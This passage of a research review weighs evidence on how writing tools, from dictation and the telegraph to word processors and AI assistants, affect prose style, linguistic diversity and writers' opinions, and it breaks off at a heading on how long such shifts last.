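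James might have been unusual, so in *Modes of Composition in Three Authors* Hoover tested Thomas Hardy, Joseph Conrad and Walter Scott, who had each switched between handwriting and dictation within a single book. Hardy wrote the first four instalments of *A Laodicean* by hand, dictated the next seven while he was ill, and wrote at least part of the last two by hand. Conrad lost part of the manuscript of "The End of the Tether" in a fire and hurriedly dictated a replacement to the novelist Ford Madox Ford. Scott dictated about half of *Ivanhoe* because of stomach pain and finished it by hand.

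In each case, Hoover cut the text into sections and had the software group them. If dictation had a style of its own, the dictated sections should have ended up together. Instead, sections mostly grouped with their neighbours in the story, however the author had produced them. The first dictated pages of "The End of the Tether" grouped with the handwritten opening, and the last dictated pages with the handwritten remainder. Conrad had expected critics to find the comparison of his dictated and written manner curious, but Hoover found little difference between the two.

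Revision does not seem to explain why these books show no break in style. James and Conrad revised heavily and could have removed the traces of dictation, but Hardy seems to have revised less and Scott very little, and their books show no break either. The American novelist Booth Tarkington provides a longer test. He began to dictate almost everything when he lost his sight in 1929, and he continued after he regained it in 1931. Hoover (2020), in *Booth Tarkington, Blindness, Dictation, and the Durability of Style*, tentatively concludes that there is almost no evidence that dictation affected his style.

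Stylometry can detect changes in an author's style, even though it relies on habits steady enough to identify an anonymous author. Its word counts pick up the drift in James's style over forty years and separate the opening of a novel from its later chapters. But they could miss a small effect of dictation, hidden under the ordinary variation from scene to scene. They also don't measure whether a dictated chapter is better planned, more candid or more conservative than a handwritten one.

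### The telegraph and the news

The argument that the telegraph changed news writing is based on the cost of telegrams. In a textbook excerpt published by the journalism training institute Poynter (2003), Chip Scanlan notes that an early rate was a penny per character and that newspapers spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on telegrams during the American Civil War. He contrasts the new style with William Howard Russell's 1854 report on the Battle of Balaklava, which Russell sent home by boat and train. Its opening sentence has 59 words about valour and chivalry and does not mention what happened. That sentence would have cost about $3 to wire at a penny per character.

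Scanlan and others say this led to the inverted pyramid, the form in which a news story gives the facts in decreasing order of importance. Scanlan quotes the communication scholar James Carey, who thought the telegraph had supplied the structure for one of the most influential literary styles of the twentieth century. Many textbooks repeat a more romantic version, in which Civil War reporters put the main facts first in case the line went dead. Scanlan rejects that version and prefers the historian David Mindich's, which traces the form to the telegram in which Edwin Stanton, the Secretary of War, reported the shooting of Abraham Lincoln in April 1865.

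In *The Evolution of the Summary News Lead*, Errico, April and colleagues checked the dates against the newspapers. They read seven issues of each of about 20 American papers for every fifth year from 1860 to 1910, as far as Los Angeles libraries had them, and counted the stories that opened with a summary lead. They defined a summary lead as a first sentence that answers who, what, where and when, and also why or how.

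| Year | Stories | With a summary lead |
|---|---|---|
| 1860 | 2,043 | 0.10% |
| 1865 | 2,002 | 0.00% |
| 1880 | 4,475 | 0.27% |
| 1895 | 6,736 | 1.14% |
| 1900 | 4,782 | 4.22% |
| 1905 | 4,174 | 6.64% |
| 1910 | 4,689 | 11.03% |

The researchers found no summary leads in 2,002 stories from 1865, the year the war ended and Stanton sent his telegram. Summary leads did not pass 1% of stories until 1895, fifty years after the telegraph came into use. Even in 1910, the *Chicago Tribune*, which used them most, had them in fewer than one story in five. Other scholars found similar dates. The German media scholar Horst Pöttker, who analysed New York papers, found that the inverted pyramid spread in the last two decades of the nineteenth century, and explained it by journalists' efforts to make news easier to take in. The American sociologist Michael Schudson studied reports of the president's annual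 message to Congress, in which the summary lead was standard by about 1900. He linked the change to reporters who had begun to see themselves as interpreters of politics.

Errico and colleagues think instead that the growth of science and education created readers who wanted facts and reporters trained to supply them. Their evidence for this is thin. Illiteracy fell and the number of high schools rose over the same decades, but many other things changed too. Their figures are much stronger evidence against the telegraph theory than for the education theory.

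The figures also do not rule out part of the telegraph theory, because Errico and colleagues looked at how stories opened and did not measure the length of the prose. They did not count a story of fewer than five sentences as having a summary lead, because they judged that there was too little for the first sentence to lead into. Most Associated Press dispatches of the period were that short. One example, from the *New York Times*, reports a woman's suicide, her age, the method and her illness in three brief sentences. One would expect a charge per character to affect texts like these. The telegraph may well have made individual dispatches terse, while newspapers went on telling longer stories in the old way for another generation.

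Newspapers kept the facts-first form long after the cost of telegrams had stopped mattering. Birkner and Keute (2026), in *Is Digitization Turning the Inverted Pyramid Upside Down?*, used automated analysis to check whether German news articles from 1924 to 2024 answered the basic questions at the beginning. The form stayed stable through the twentieth century and only came under pressure online. This suggests that editors and readers had other reasons for keeping it.

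### Word processors

The evidence on word processors includes experiments as well as old texts. Baron collected complaints that computers made writing too fast and too easy. A 1989 study by the writing researcher Christina Haas gives these complaints some support. She asked people to think aloud while they wrote with pen and paper, with a word processor, or with both. With the word processor alone, they planned less, especially before they began to write. They also spent less of their planning on the ideas and shape of the text and more on what to write next.

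Planning is part of thinking, at least while somebody is writing, so the change in planning is the best evidence in the history of these tools for a modest version of Ong's view. It isn't evidence of a lasting change in the mind, though. People who plan less on paper may also make up for it later, because a word processor lets them move misplaced paragraphs.

In a 1993 meta-analysis, Robert Bangert-Drowns combined the results of 32 comparisons of schoolchildren who had the same writing lessons with or without word processors. Those who used word processors wrote longer and somewhat better texts, and weak writers improved most. The word processor users did not come to like writing any more than the other students did.

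Ten years later, Amie Goldberg, Michael Russell and Abigail Cook combined 26 studies from 1992 to 2002 that compared pupils writing on computers with pupils writing on paper. The computer groups wrote more, with an effect size of 0.50 across 14 studies, and raters judged their writing better, with an effect size of 0.41 across 15. If one child were picked at random from each group, the child with the computer would have written the longer text about 64% of the time and the better one about 61%. Six studies looked at how pupils revised, and their results were mixed, which is surprising because easy revision is the main thing a word processor offers.

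These effects are real and larger than many in education, but they are averages over children who were learning to write, often in classes where the computers came with new ways of teaching. Hoover's work on novelists who moved to word processors suggests the opposite. Arthur C. Clarke and Octavia Butler each changed from typewriter to word processor in the middle of a novel, and Ian McEwan did so after writing two books by hand. Hoover's 2021 book covers them along with authors who began to dictate, and he concludes that, in general, style is extremely resistant to changes in writing method.

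Both findings can be true. A novelist might write a longer draft or reorder the chapters and still use "but" and "of" as often as he always has. An experienced author also has less to gain from an easier way to correct mistakes than an eleven-year-old who spells poorly. The studies measure different things in different people, so the results for novelists don't disprove the results for children.

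Individual careers are hard to interpret as evidence because other things change along with the writing tool. Stephen King switched to a word processor in 1981 and later wrote two novels by hand. But he has said that he wrote under the influence of alcohol or cocaine until at least 1989, and he wrote the second handwritten novel on strong painkillers after a van hit him in 1999. Hoover acknowledges these complications. Several other writers changed tools because of wrist pain, gout or blindness, any of which might also affect how a person writes. This makes the lack of visible breaks in style more impressive, because any effects of the illness and the new tool would have had to cancel each other out every time.

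### Effects on opinions

Hoover counted words, Errico and colleagues counted opening sentences, and the classroom researchers measured length and quality. Bangert-Drowns also looked at attitudes, but only attitudes to writing. None of them asked writers for their opinions on a public question before and after a change of tools, so this research gives no estimate to compare with the shift of nearly half a point on a five-point scale that Williams-Ceci and colleagues measured.

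Of the claims about earlier tools, the one about the telegraph comes closest to being about opinion. Scanlan relates that the Associated Press agreed, at one of its first meetings, to keep its stories brief and free of the partisanship usual in American newspapers. Carey argues that a wire service could not take sides because it had to sell the same story to papers of every political colour. If he is right, the telegraph weakened the opinions expressed in a great many texts. But the change came from the newspapers that bought the stories, and the reporters who wrote them may have been as partisan as ever.

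The older tools also differ from a writing assistant in what they contribute. A pencil, a telegraph key and a 1980s word processor can make a sentence easier or harder to produce, but they add no words, so they cannot favour one side on whether a state should keep its maths test. Spelling checkers and predictive keyboards come closer because they do suggest words. Someone who uses Baron's pattern to dismiss the Cornell results is reasoning from tools that lacked the feature in dispute. The pattern is still a good reason not to treat alarm as evidence, and Hoover's studies are a good reason not to assume that a new tool must change style.

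Writing can take decades to change after a new tool arrives. Summary leads took about half a century to go from almost none to one story in nine, and a historian surveying newspapers in 1880 would have reported that the telegraph had not changed the form of the news. ChatGPT was released only four years ago. Holzwarth, González-Márquez and Kobak have already found signs of assistants in a large share of biomedical papers, a much faster change than any in the newspaper record, though a marker word such as "these" reflects style rather than opinion.

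## The view that the larger effect is on style and variety

The novelists Hoover studied kept their style when they changed tools, but every word was still their own. An assistant that rewrites a paragraph supplies some of the words, so writers can lose their style much more easily. Some researchers think this effect on style matters more than persuasion, because an assistant may change few people's minds but can affect the wording of almost anything its users write. Even a reply about a meeting has a style, and millions of people now get help with such replies from the same few models.

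*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity in the Age of Large Language Models* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), from the University of Southern California, makes the fullest case for this view. *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in August 2026. The paper starts from the fact that people express the same idea differently, in ways that give clues to their age, region, politics and state of mind. Psychologists use these differences to look for signs of depression, and linguists use them to trace how communities differ. If everyone's text passes through the same model, it may keep its content but lose these clues. This decline in the differences between texts by different people is called homogenization.

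Sourati and colleagues attribute the convergence to the models' training, which favours common phrasings and then the tastes of a limited set of human evaluators. They expect the convergence to increase as developers train new models on AI-assisted texts. Raising the temperature is not enough to restore the lost variation, according to *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought* (2025). Sourati told USC Dornsife, the university's college of letters, arts and sciences, that the models also "subtly redefine what counts as credible speech". The evidence for this effect on readers' standards is thinner than the evidence about texts.

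### Averages and spread

People's writing styles can all change without becoming alike. Suppose five neighbours each write a 100-word post, and someone counts the different words in each.

| | Different words per post | Average | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 50, 55, 60, 65, 70 | 60 | 50 |
| Every post gains five | 55, 60, 65, 70, 75 | 65 | 50 |
| Every post moves towards the middle | 53, 56, 60, 64, 67 | 60 | 26 |

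Variance is the average squared distance from the average. When every post gains five words, the neighbours' style changes but they differ from each other as much as before. When the posts move towards the middle, the average stays at 60 but the variance falls by 48%. This homogenization would make it harder for a stranger to tell the neighbours apart by their vocabulary. Because variance uses squared distances, the typical distance from the average, or standard deviation, falls by only 28%.

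Sourati and colleagues averaged five features of each text into a score for writing complexity. Four concern vocabulary: the share of different words, the chance that two randomly drawn words are the same, how unpredictable the choice of words is, and how many words occur only once. The fifth is the average distance between words that belong together grammatically, such as a verb and its subject. The score therefore measures mostly vocabulary and a little syntax, but not tone, humour or the order of an argument. Some of the features also depend on length, because a long text repeats more words than a short one. If an assistant made texts more equal in length, that alone would remove some of the variance.

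### Rewritten stories and abstracts

To test rewriting directly, Sourati and colleagues had GPT-3.5, Llama 3 70B and Gemini Pro rewrite 1,000 stories from a Reddit writing forum and 1,000 computer science abstracts, all from before ChatGPT's release. The requests were neutral, such as "Rephrase the following text". They report that the variance of the complexity score fell by 21 to 50%, depending on the model and the kind of text, which means the typical distance from the average fell by 11 to 29%.

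The results are less uniform than the headline range suggests. The twelve main comparisons covered three models, two kinds of text and two requests. Variance fell by between 16 and 50% in eleven of them, but rose by 23% in the twelfth, where Llama 3 corrected the grammar and syntax of the abstracts. The developer's choices and the user's request therefore affect the outcome. All three models are several generations old, and newer ones may reduce variety in style more or less.

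The rewrites mostly kept the original meaning, at least by the researchers' measure. They compared texts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that are similar when texts have similar content. In 87% of cases, the original and the rewrite had a similarity above 0.95, where 1 is the maximum. Four of the researchers also compared 20 pairs of Reddit texts by reading them and judged nearly all of them very similar. A high score shows that a rewrite is about the same things, but it can miss a softened claim or a lost qualification. Other researchers have examined such changes more closely.

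Most of the more than 880,000 texts in the study's seven datasets come from its other half, which looked for the same change in real-world writing. Sourati and colleagues tracked about 318,000 Reddit stories, 380,000 local news articles and 80,000 computer science abstracts month by month from 2018. After ChatGPT's release, variance began to fall or fell faster in all three collections, while average complexity rose. Variance in the abstracts was already falling before the release, though, so some of the convergence among computer scientists has another cause.

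The researchers then tested whether the share of AI-written texts in earlier months helped predict later variance better than past variance alone. It did for the abstracts and the Reddit stories but not for the news articles, where editors may have limited changes in style. The Reddit result is less reliable than it looks because it relies on a 20-month delay, which requires estimating about 40 coefficients from about 60 usable months of data. The rewriting experiment is better evidence that assistants cause convergence than the monthly figures, which are more useful for showing that convergence has reached published text.

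Sourati and colleagues also tested whether rewriting removes information about writers. They trained classifiers, programs that sort texts into categories, to predict authors' traits from essays, Facebook posts and speeches in the US Congress, and then ran them on rewritten versions. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the scores fell by about 0.06 on average. The score for a member of Congress's party fell from 0.66 to 0.59, and the score for a speaker's age group fell from 0.35 to 0.26, barely above the 0.24 that guessing achieves. The errors were skewed toward classifying authors as older, male and Democratic.

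These figures may overstate the loss of clues. The classifiers were trained only on original texts, and one trained on rewritten texts might find new clues. The researchers also treated some links between words and traits as lost when they were no longer statistically significant, though not all of these had weakened much. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release on the study, lists the link between pronouns and extraversion among those that weakened, but the correlation was already tiny and barely changed, from 0.064 to 0.055. The link between gender and words for negative emotions is a clearer example of weakening. Women used more of these words than men in the original speeches, with an effect size of 0.25, which rewriting cut to 0.09.

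### Indian and American writers

Some of the variety in writing comes from differences between cultures. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 people in India and 58 in the United States wrote four short texts in English. Three were about their favourite food, public figure and festival, and the fourth was an email asking a boss for two weeks' leave. A random selection of participants got inline suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o. Unlike the assistants in the persuasion research that Naaman also leads, this one had no instruction to favour anything. Its first suggestions were still pizza or sushi for the favourite food and Christmas for the festival.

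The assistant cut the Indian participants' average time per text from 278 to 180 seconds (35%) and the Americans' from 232 to 161 seconds (30%). The difference between these savings could be due to chance. Agarwal and colleagues still conclude that the Americans benefited more, because the Indian participants accepted more suggestions and wrote fewer words per second for each one accepted. That measure is close to circular, because dividing writing speed by the number of accepted suggestions will usually give a lower figure for whichever group accepts more. The Indian participants did have to change or delete accepted suggestions slightly more often, in 64% of texts against 59%, which is more direct evidence that the suggestions suited them less well.

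Texts by Indian and American participants became more alike with the assistant, their average similarity rising from 0.48 to 0.54 (an effect size of 0.44). To see how much each group had shifted, Agarwal and colleagues compared assisted texts from each country with unassisted texts from the other. Indian participants moved more towards the Americans' natural writing (an effect size of 0.22) than Americans did towards the Indians' (0.12). The 0.44 is not comparable with the effect sizes of about 0.2 that Jakesch and colleagues found for opinions, because it describes pairs of texts rather than individual people's answers.

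The assistant made the two nationalities' writing more alike even in the leave email, which mentions no dishes or festivals, so the convergence is not just a matter of replacing Indian dishes with Western ones. A classifier could tell the two groups' emails apart 83% of the time without the assistant and 60% with it. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right for 55% of the assisted emails. Corrections alone do not explain the convergence either, since the assistant reduced errors by similar amounts in both groups, according to a grammar checker.

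Examples from the study show the kind of detail missing from the assisted texts. One Indian participant writing without the assistant described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family at Diwali, lighting earthen lamps and letting off crackers. Another, writing with it, mentioned lights, sweets, family gatherings and exchanging gifts. An unassisted writer explained that Malabar-style biryani uses nutmeg and goes with date chutney, while an assisted one praised its "rich flavors and spices". The assisted texts are accurate, but much of what they say would fit any festival or any spicy dish. The researchers chose these examples, and different people wrote the assisted and unassisted texts.

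The study had only 118 participants, but its main comparison treats 6,960 pairs of their texts as separate observations, so the extremely low p-values it reports are too low. It also had too few participants to show whether the suggestions changed preferences. For example, three assisted Indian texts named sushi as the favourite food and no unassisted one did, but the groups had only 36 and 24 members.

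### Words in published text

Studies of published text cover far more writing but give less information about how it was written. *Delving into LLM-assisted writing in biomedical publications through excess vocabulary* (Kobak, González-Márquez and colleagues, 2025) compares how often words appeared in 15.1 million biomedical abstracts with the frequency expected from earlier years, much as pandemic researchers estimate excess deaths. "Delves" appeared 28 times as often in 2024 as expected.

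In 2021, the words that appeared unusually often in biomedical abstracts were mostly nouns about the subject of research, such as "coronavirus". In 2024 there were more than twice as many such words, and nearly all were words of style, such as "showcasing" and "crucial". No scientific discovery explains this rise, so Kobak and colleagues attribute it to language models. They estimate that at least 13.5% of the 2024 abstracts were processed with one. Holzwarth and colleagues, a team that includes Kobak, later refined the method and estimated a 2024 share of 31% in a collection of open-access papers.

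Neither estimate can distinguish text written by a model from text by a scientist who has picked up the model's vocabulary, since both would use "delves" in an abstract. Kobak and colleagues acknowledge this, and suppose that such borrowing is a much smaller and slower effect. That is plausible for 2023 and 2024, when the jump was too sudden for changing habits to explain most of it, but the assumption becomes less safe each year.

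A word can also become more common without making texts more alike. For a feature that a text either has or lacks, the variance is p(1 − p), where p is the share of texts that have it. Holzwarth and colleagues found "these" in 50% of abstracts instead of the expected 33%, so the variance is 0.25 instead of 0.22, and abstracts differ slightly more in whether they use the word. Sourati and colleagues' measurements are therefore more relevant to variety than a list of popular words.

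A comparison between countries gives better evidence of convergence in science. Before 2023, the marker words were much rarer in papers from countries where most people are not native English speakers than in papers from Britain, the United States and other mostly English-speaking countries. Holzwarth and colleagues found that this difference had almost disappeared by 2025.

Bestvater, Smith and colleagues at the Pew Research Center (2026), in *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, used a model trained to recognise AI text on a sample of 490,000 English-language web pages from 2021 to July 2026. The model flagged 10% of the July 2026 pages, and 35% of those with a publication date after ChatGPT's release. Only 10 to 15% of pages carry a date, according to Pew's notes on its method, and the model flagged about 1% of pages even before ChatGPT's release. *The uneven rise of AI-generated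 web content* (2026) corrects for the detector's errors and for the mix of pages in the sample, and estimates that about one page in four had AI-generated text in August 2026. Both analyses show a steep rise, but the estimated level depends heavily on the method.

Pew used a detector to sort pages into those with and without signs of AI, a rough way to separate machine text from human text, but its word and punctuation counts cover both groups. On pages published since ChatGPT's release, em dashes rose from 5.8 per 10,000 words in early 2023 to 11.2 in early 2026, and phrases of the form "it's not just X, it's Y" rose from 0.9 to 2.4. Words typical of AI writing, such as "pivotal" and "tapestry", more than doubled but then fell slightly after late 2025, while the share of flagged pages kept growing. Newer models may use these words less, and people may also be avoiding them. Bestvater, quoted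 in Slashdot's *Is ChatGPT Changing How You're Writing?* (2026), said he had seen anecdotes of writers giving up em dashes. If people are avoiding features of AI writing, assistants are also changing the style of those who refuse to use them.

### Words in speech

Speech offers a cleaner test than writing because people can't paste a chatbot's answer into a live conversation. Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025), in *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, compared about 11 million words of unscripted talk from science and technology podcasts before 2022 with about as many from after it. Use of 20 words that language models overuse rose by about 23% overall, while synonyms such as "explore" for "delve" barely changed as a group. "Surpass" and "boast" more than doubled, but "crucial" and "realm" fell. "Delve" rose by 47%, though the counts were too small to be conclusive. Anderson and colleagues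 leave open whether exposure to AI caused the overall rise, since fashionable words also spread without AI.

Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, tried to determine whether ChatGPT has changed how people speak. They used a classifier to select 824,634 podcast episodes of unscripted conversation. To forecast how often people would have used each word that ChatGPT favours if it had not been released, they combined data on other words whose use had followed the same path before the release. In science and technology podcasts, the use of "delve" was 44% above the forecast between 13 and 18 months after the release. Of the 36 words ChatGPT favours most, 28 rose in use.

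Use of "delve" then fell, and was recently 15% below forecast in those podcasts. By then the public had learned to associate the word with ChatGPT, and newer models used it less. Other words, including "meticulous" and "showcase", have stayed at their higher levels. People evidently pick up some of a model's words and can later drop them, which counts against the idea that speech only becomes more like a model's.

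Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot was randomly assigned to use one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the participants described new pictures aloud without the chatbot. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. This is direct evidence that people adopt a chatbot's words, though not that they keep them for longer than a few minutes. People also pick up words from human partners, and a chatbot differs mainly in that it talks to hundreds of millions of people at once.

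### Convergence as a benefit

People may want some of this convergence. More than 80% of indexed scientific journals publish in English, according to *Applications of Large Language Models in Medical Research*, which puts researchers who aren't native speakers at a disadvantage when they prepare papers, answer reviewers and build careers. Holzwarth and colleagues' estimates fit this explanation, with signs of AI assistance in 85% of papers from South Korea in 2025, compared with 28% from the United Kingdom. A Korean biologist whose paper now reads like a British one may feel that an unfair obstacle has been removed. Even the loss of clues about her background can help her, because a reviewer who cannot tell that English is her second language cannot hold it against her. Sourati and colleagues accept that fewer clues could also mean less surveillance and discrimination.

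A fall in variance doesn't by itself show whether writing has lost character or the minimum standard has risen. Suppose five people write job applications that deserve marks of 3, 5, 6, 7 and 9 out of 10, and an assistant raises them to 6, 6, 7, 7 and 9. The variance falls from 4 to 1.2, but no application gets worse. The Indian participants in Agarwal and colleagues' study gained in a similar way. They had used a smaller share of distinct words than the Americans, and the assistant closed the gap.

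In a 2024 experiment by Anil Doshi and Oliver Hauser, writers who could get ideas from a language model produced very short stories that readers found more creative and better written. The less creative writers gained most. But the assisted stories were also more like one another. Each writer had a reason to use the model, but if all of them did, readers would get a narrower range of stories.

*LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026) uses a classifier to separate papers in health informatics, the study of medical data and computing, written with a language model's help from those written without it. The assisted papers covered a narrower range of topics and meanings, but they drew on more diverse earlier research, came from more countries, and had similar visibility and impact. The researchers did not assign the assistants at random, so the narrower range may reflect which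 scientists use them and what they study.

The argument that assistants put writers on an equal footing relies mostly on who uses them and how polished the results are. Holzwarth and colleagues' word counts cannot show whether a Korean biologist's paper had a better chance of acceptance, or whether she would have preferred to keep some of her own phrasing. An assistant can also correct a writer's English without removing references to Laxmi and the earthen lamps.

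Sourati and colleagues warn that as writing styles converge, doctors may miss signs of depression, employers may favour polished applicants, and narrower language could narrow thought. But they studied texts and classifiers, and did not observe clinics, hiring panels or anyone's thinking. Their rewriting test also had a model rewrite whole texts, whereas many people accept a phrase here and there or ask for a new version of one sentence.

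## Why suggestions might change a mind, and whether the change lasts

The Cornell researchers asked people for their opinions within minutes of their finishing a text. An answer given that soon might reflect a new belief, or only what was on the writer's mind. To support the claim that assistants persuade their users, the effect would have to last until the user next votes or argues about the subject. Someone who thinks assistants mainly change wording can accept the survey results and still doubt that anybody changed their mind.

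A respectable theory supports this doubt. The political scientist John Zaller argued in 1992 that most people don't have finished opinions. They hold a mixture of considerations for and against something, and they answer a survey from the few that come to mind. Suppose the teacher from the earlier examples knows four reasons for keeping the yearly maths test and eight for dropping it, and three of the twelve come to mind at random when she is surveyed. There is about a 24% chance that most of the three will favour keeping the test. If an assistant has just mentioned one of the four, so that it is sure to come to mind, the chance rises to 49%. She has learned nothing new, but she is about twice as likely to answer on the assistant's side. A week later the effect should be gone, unless something else happened while she was writing.

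### How writing might change an opinion

The simplest possibility is that a suggestion contains a good argument the writer did not know. In that case, the argument would persuade her just as well if she read it elsewhere, and the change should last as long as she remembers it. The 2026 comparison with a list of the model's arguments suggests that this explains only part of the shift.

Sterling Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the 2026 experiments were not designed to isolate a mechanism, and named three possible ones, all from older research on people who argue for a view they do not hold. *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance* (Festinger and Carlsmith, 1959) begins by describing two such studies, by Irving Janis and Bert King. People who had to improvise a speech for a position they disagreed with moved towards it more than people who only heard the speech or read out a prepared one.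 Janis and King thought that the improvisers had convinced themselves by thinking up new arguments. Janis later called this process biased scanning, in which someone who agrees to argue for a side searches for reasons to support it and for a while neglects reasons for other sides. But *Effect of situational and personality variables on improvisation and attitude change*, an experiment with similar speeches, found no relation between how much people improvised and how far their attitudes moved.

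In *The Open-Mindedness of the Counterattitudinal Role Player*, Greenwald (1969) asked 50 students whether college education should be general or specialised. He told each to expect to write essays for one side, which he had picked arbitrarily, and had them judge ten arguments. Students who expected to defend their own view mostly accepted the arguments for it and rejected the rest, while those who expected to argue against it accepted about as many from each side. Before writing anything, the students then rated their opinions from 0 to 20, with higher numbers favouring specialised education. Among those who had first favoured general education, the average was 10.2 if they expected to argue for specialised education and 6.9 if they did not. Greenwald concluded that such assignments change opinions largely because they get people to consider the other side fairly. If he is right, reading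 suggestions while preparing to use them could change a writer's mind even if they accept none.

Festinger and Carlsmith had a different explanation, based on Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, which holds that people feel uneasy when their beliefs and actions conflict. They had students spend an hour on dull tasks, such as turning pegs a quarter turn at a time, and then paid some $1 and others $20 to tell the next participant that the tasks were enjoyable. On a scale from −5 to 5, students who got $1 later rated the tasks at 1.35, compared with −0.05 for those who got $20 and −0.45 for those who had not lied. According to the theory, a student could excuse a lie that paid $20, but one who had lied for $1 could ease the conflict only by deciding that the tasks had not been so bad.

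The psychologist Daryl Bem thought that attitudes could change in this way without any unease. In his theory of self-perception, people often work out their own attitudes from their behaviour, much as an observer would. In 1967 he described the experiment to students who had not taken part and asked them to guess how much a participant had enjoyed the tasks. Their guesses followed the same pattern as the participants' own ratings. On this account, the teacher rereads her post, sees a defence of the maths test in her own name and concludes that she must quite like the test.

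People tend to keep a default, such as a pension they get unless they opt out, which explains why a suggestion gets into a post. This tendency doesn't explain why the writer would later agree with the suggestion, so a theory based on defaults also needs one of the other mechanisms to account for the change in belief.

| Explanation | Whose opinion should change | How long the change should last |
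|---|---|---|
| New information | Anyone who reads an argument they did not know, with or without writing | While they remember the argument |
| Biased scanning | Anyone whom the suggestions lead to think about one side, even if they accept none | Until other reasons come back to mind |
| Cognitive dissonance | People whose text contradicts their opinion and who feel responsible for it | Possibly long, because the new opinion removes the conflict |
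| Self-perception | People whose text leans towards the assistant, especially if they had no firm view | While they remember the text as their own |
| Default alone | Nobody, although the texts change | No change to last |

The last column is the least certain because the theories' founders focused on why attitudes change and said less about how fast they change back.

### The replication with 39 laboratories

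Most later research on dissonance replaced the money with a choice. Researchers asked students to write an essay against their own view and either reminded them that they were free to refuse or just told them to begin. Students who believe they chose freely can't blame the experimenter, so they should feel more dissonance and change their opinions more. In one such study in 1983, with ten students in each group, Robert Croyle and Joel Cooper found an effect size of 2.40, about five times what researchers usually call medium.

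*A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance* (Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues, 2024) tested a modified version of that study on 4,898 students in 19 countries. In nearly all of the 39 laboratories, the students read that their university was considering a substantial increase in tuition fees and that a committee needed arguments in favour. One group was reminded that they could refuse to write these arguments, and another was told to start. A third group suggested other topics for future committees. Everyone had up to five minutes to write three short paragraphs, and then rated the fee increase from 1 (strongly disagree) to 9 (strongly agree).

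The reminder made students feel freer to refuse but did not affect their opinions. Students who had a choice rated the increase at 2.60, and those who did not rated it at 2.66. The classic effect did not appear in a study with more than a hundred times as many people. *When Replication Fails* (Sleegers et al., 2024), a reply to commentaries on the replication, argues that the wider literature, with its many small studies, also gives substantial reason to doubt the method's reliability.

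The effect of the essay itself did survive. Students who had argued for higher fees rated them more favourably than students who had written about something else, with an effect size of 0.26. Most of the laboratories had also asked for the students' opinions at least a week earlier. In those, the two groups that argued for the increase moved 1.00 and 0.97 points towards it, against 0.47 for the neutral group, an effect size of 0.31 for the students with a free choice. (Without the neutral group, the effect would look twice as large.)

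Vaidis and colleagues do not think their results decide between the theories. Students who argued against their own view felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the neutral group, which self-perception theory does not predict. But the more uncomfortable they felt, the less they favoured the fee increase afterwards, which seems to count against the idea that discomfort drives the change. It may be that the students most opposed to the increase found the task most uncomfortable and changed their views least. Students may also have persuaded themselves simply by spending five minutes on reasons for higher fees.

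The shifts of about 0.2 that Jakesch and colleagues found are no larger than those that people produce in their own opinions by writing without any machine. A slanted assistant therefore doesn't need unusual persuasive powers to have such an effect. It only has to get people to write for one side without being told to. In the sceptics' favour, the students in the replication gave their final opinions directly after the essay, so this large and careful study also leaves open how long the shifts last.

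### Reactive writing

Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people from the United States and Britain to find out what happens between a suggestion and a finished text. Each person wrote about whether social media is good for society, using an assistant that either praised or criticised social media, and joined a video call immediately afterwards. The interviewer replayed the session from the logs, stopped when a suggestion appeared, and asked what the writer had been thinking.

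Suggestions appeared when a writer paused for a second or two, which is when people plan the next sentence. The writer's attention could then shift to reading the suggestion, which Bhat and colleagues call attention capture. One participant with professional writing training said, "Well, now I'm not thinking about what I'm writing. I'm reading the sentence," and typed fast to keep the suggestions from appearing.

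Participants then decided whether to include the suggestion, mostly by asking themselves if they agreed with it. That is much easier than working out their own opinion, and many suggestions passed the test. One participant who had planned to write mainly about the benefits of social media accepted critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". Another read every suggestion in full at first, but after about four sentences trusted the assistant enough to press Tab without reading to the end. A third described the suggestions as "more like a default".

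People made accepted suggestions their own by shortening them, swapping in words they used more often, or adding examples from their lives. One participant kept a sentence claiming that social media is, overall, good for society, but deleted "overall" because they were unsure whether the benefits outweighed the harms. Rejected suggestions could also influence what people wrote about, as when two participants who disagreed with the assistant wrote counterarguments on the subjects it had raised. Bhat and colleagues call this pattern reactive writing, because people mostly judge and extend outside ideas instead of starting with their own.

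Defaults and easy agreement explain why these participants accepted suggestions. Their own additions could then have persuaded them, since people tend to believe arguments they have worked out themselves. One participant described something very like biased scanning, saying that after a suggestion about harms, "I started thinking less about the pros". The accounts show little sign of dissonance, as participants felt in control, and one who noticed moving away from a neutral position was "fine with it". Still, a replay can help people remember what they did without helping them know why, and 19 interviews can't show how common any of this is.

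The researchers used language models to split the texts and suggestions from the 2023 experiment's 1,291 logged sessions into short segments and sort these into 20 topics, such as addiction or contact with friends and family. The odds of writing about a topic were 3.97 times as high when the assistant had suggested it, and 1.65 times as high when counting only text the writers typed themselves. Each further suggestion on a topic was associated with about 4.4 more words on it, roughly two of them typed by the writer.

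Reading the suggestions also took time, which helps explain why assisted writers finished only about 7.5% sooner. Suggestions were on their screens for around 110 seconds per essay. The researchers calculated that suggestions would have been visible for 72 seconds during the control group's ordinary pauses. The difference of about 40 seconds is a conservative estimate of the extra time people spent considering the suggestions.

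The topic figures are correlational, since writers who begin on a topic get suggestions about it, and Bhat and colleagues say that their work is not strictly causal. A better test would randomly assign suggestion topics during a session, so that some writers who mention addiction get a suggestion about friends and family. The topic analysis also stops at the finished essay. It shows well how an assistant can change the opinion a writer expresses, but that the writer's attitude changes too is still an inference from the older experiments.

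### How long shifts last

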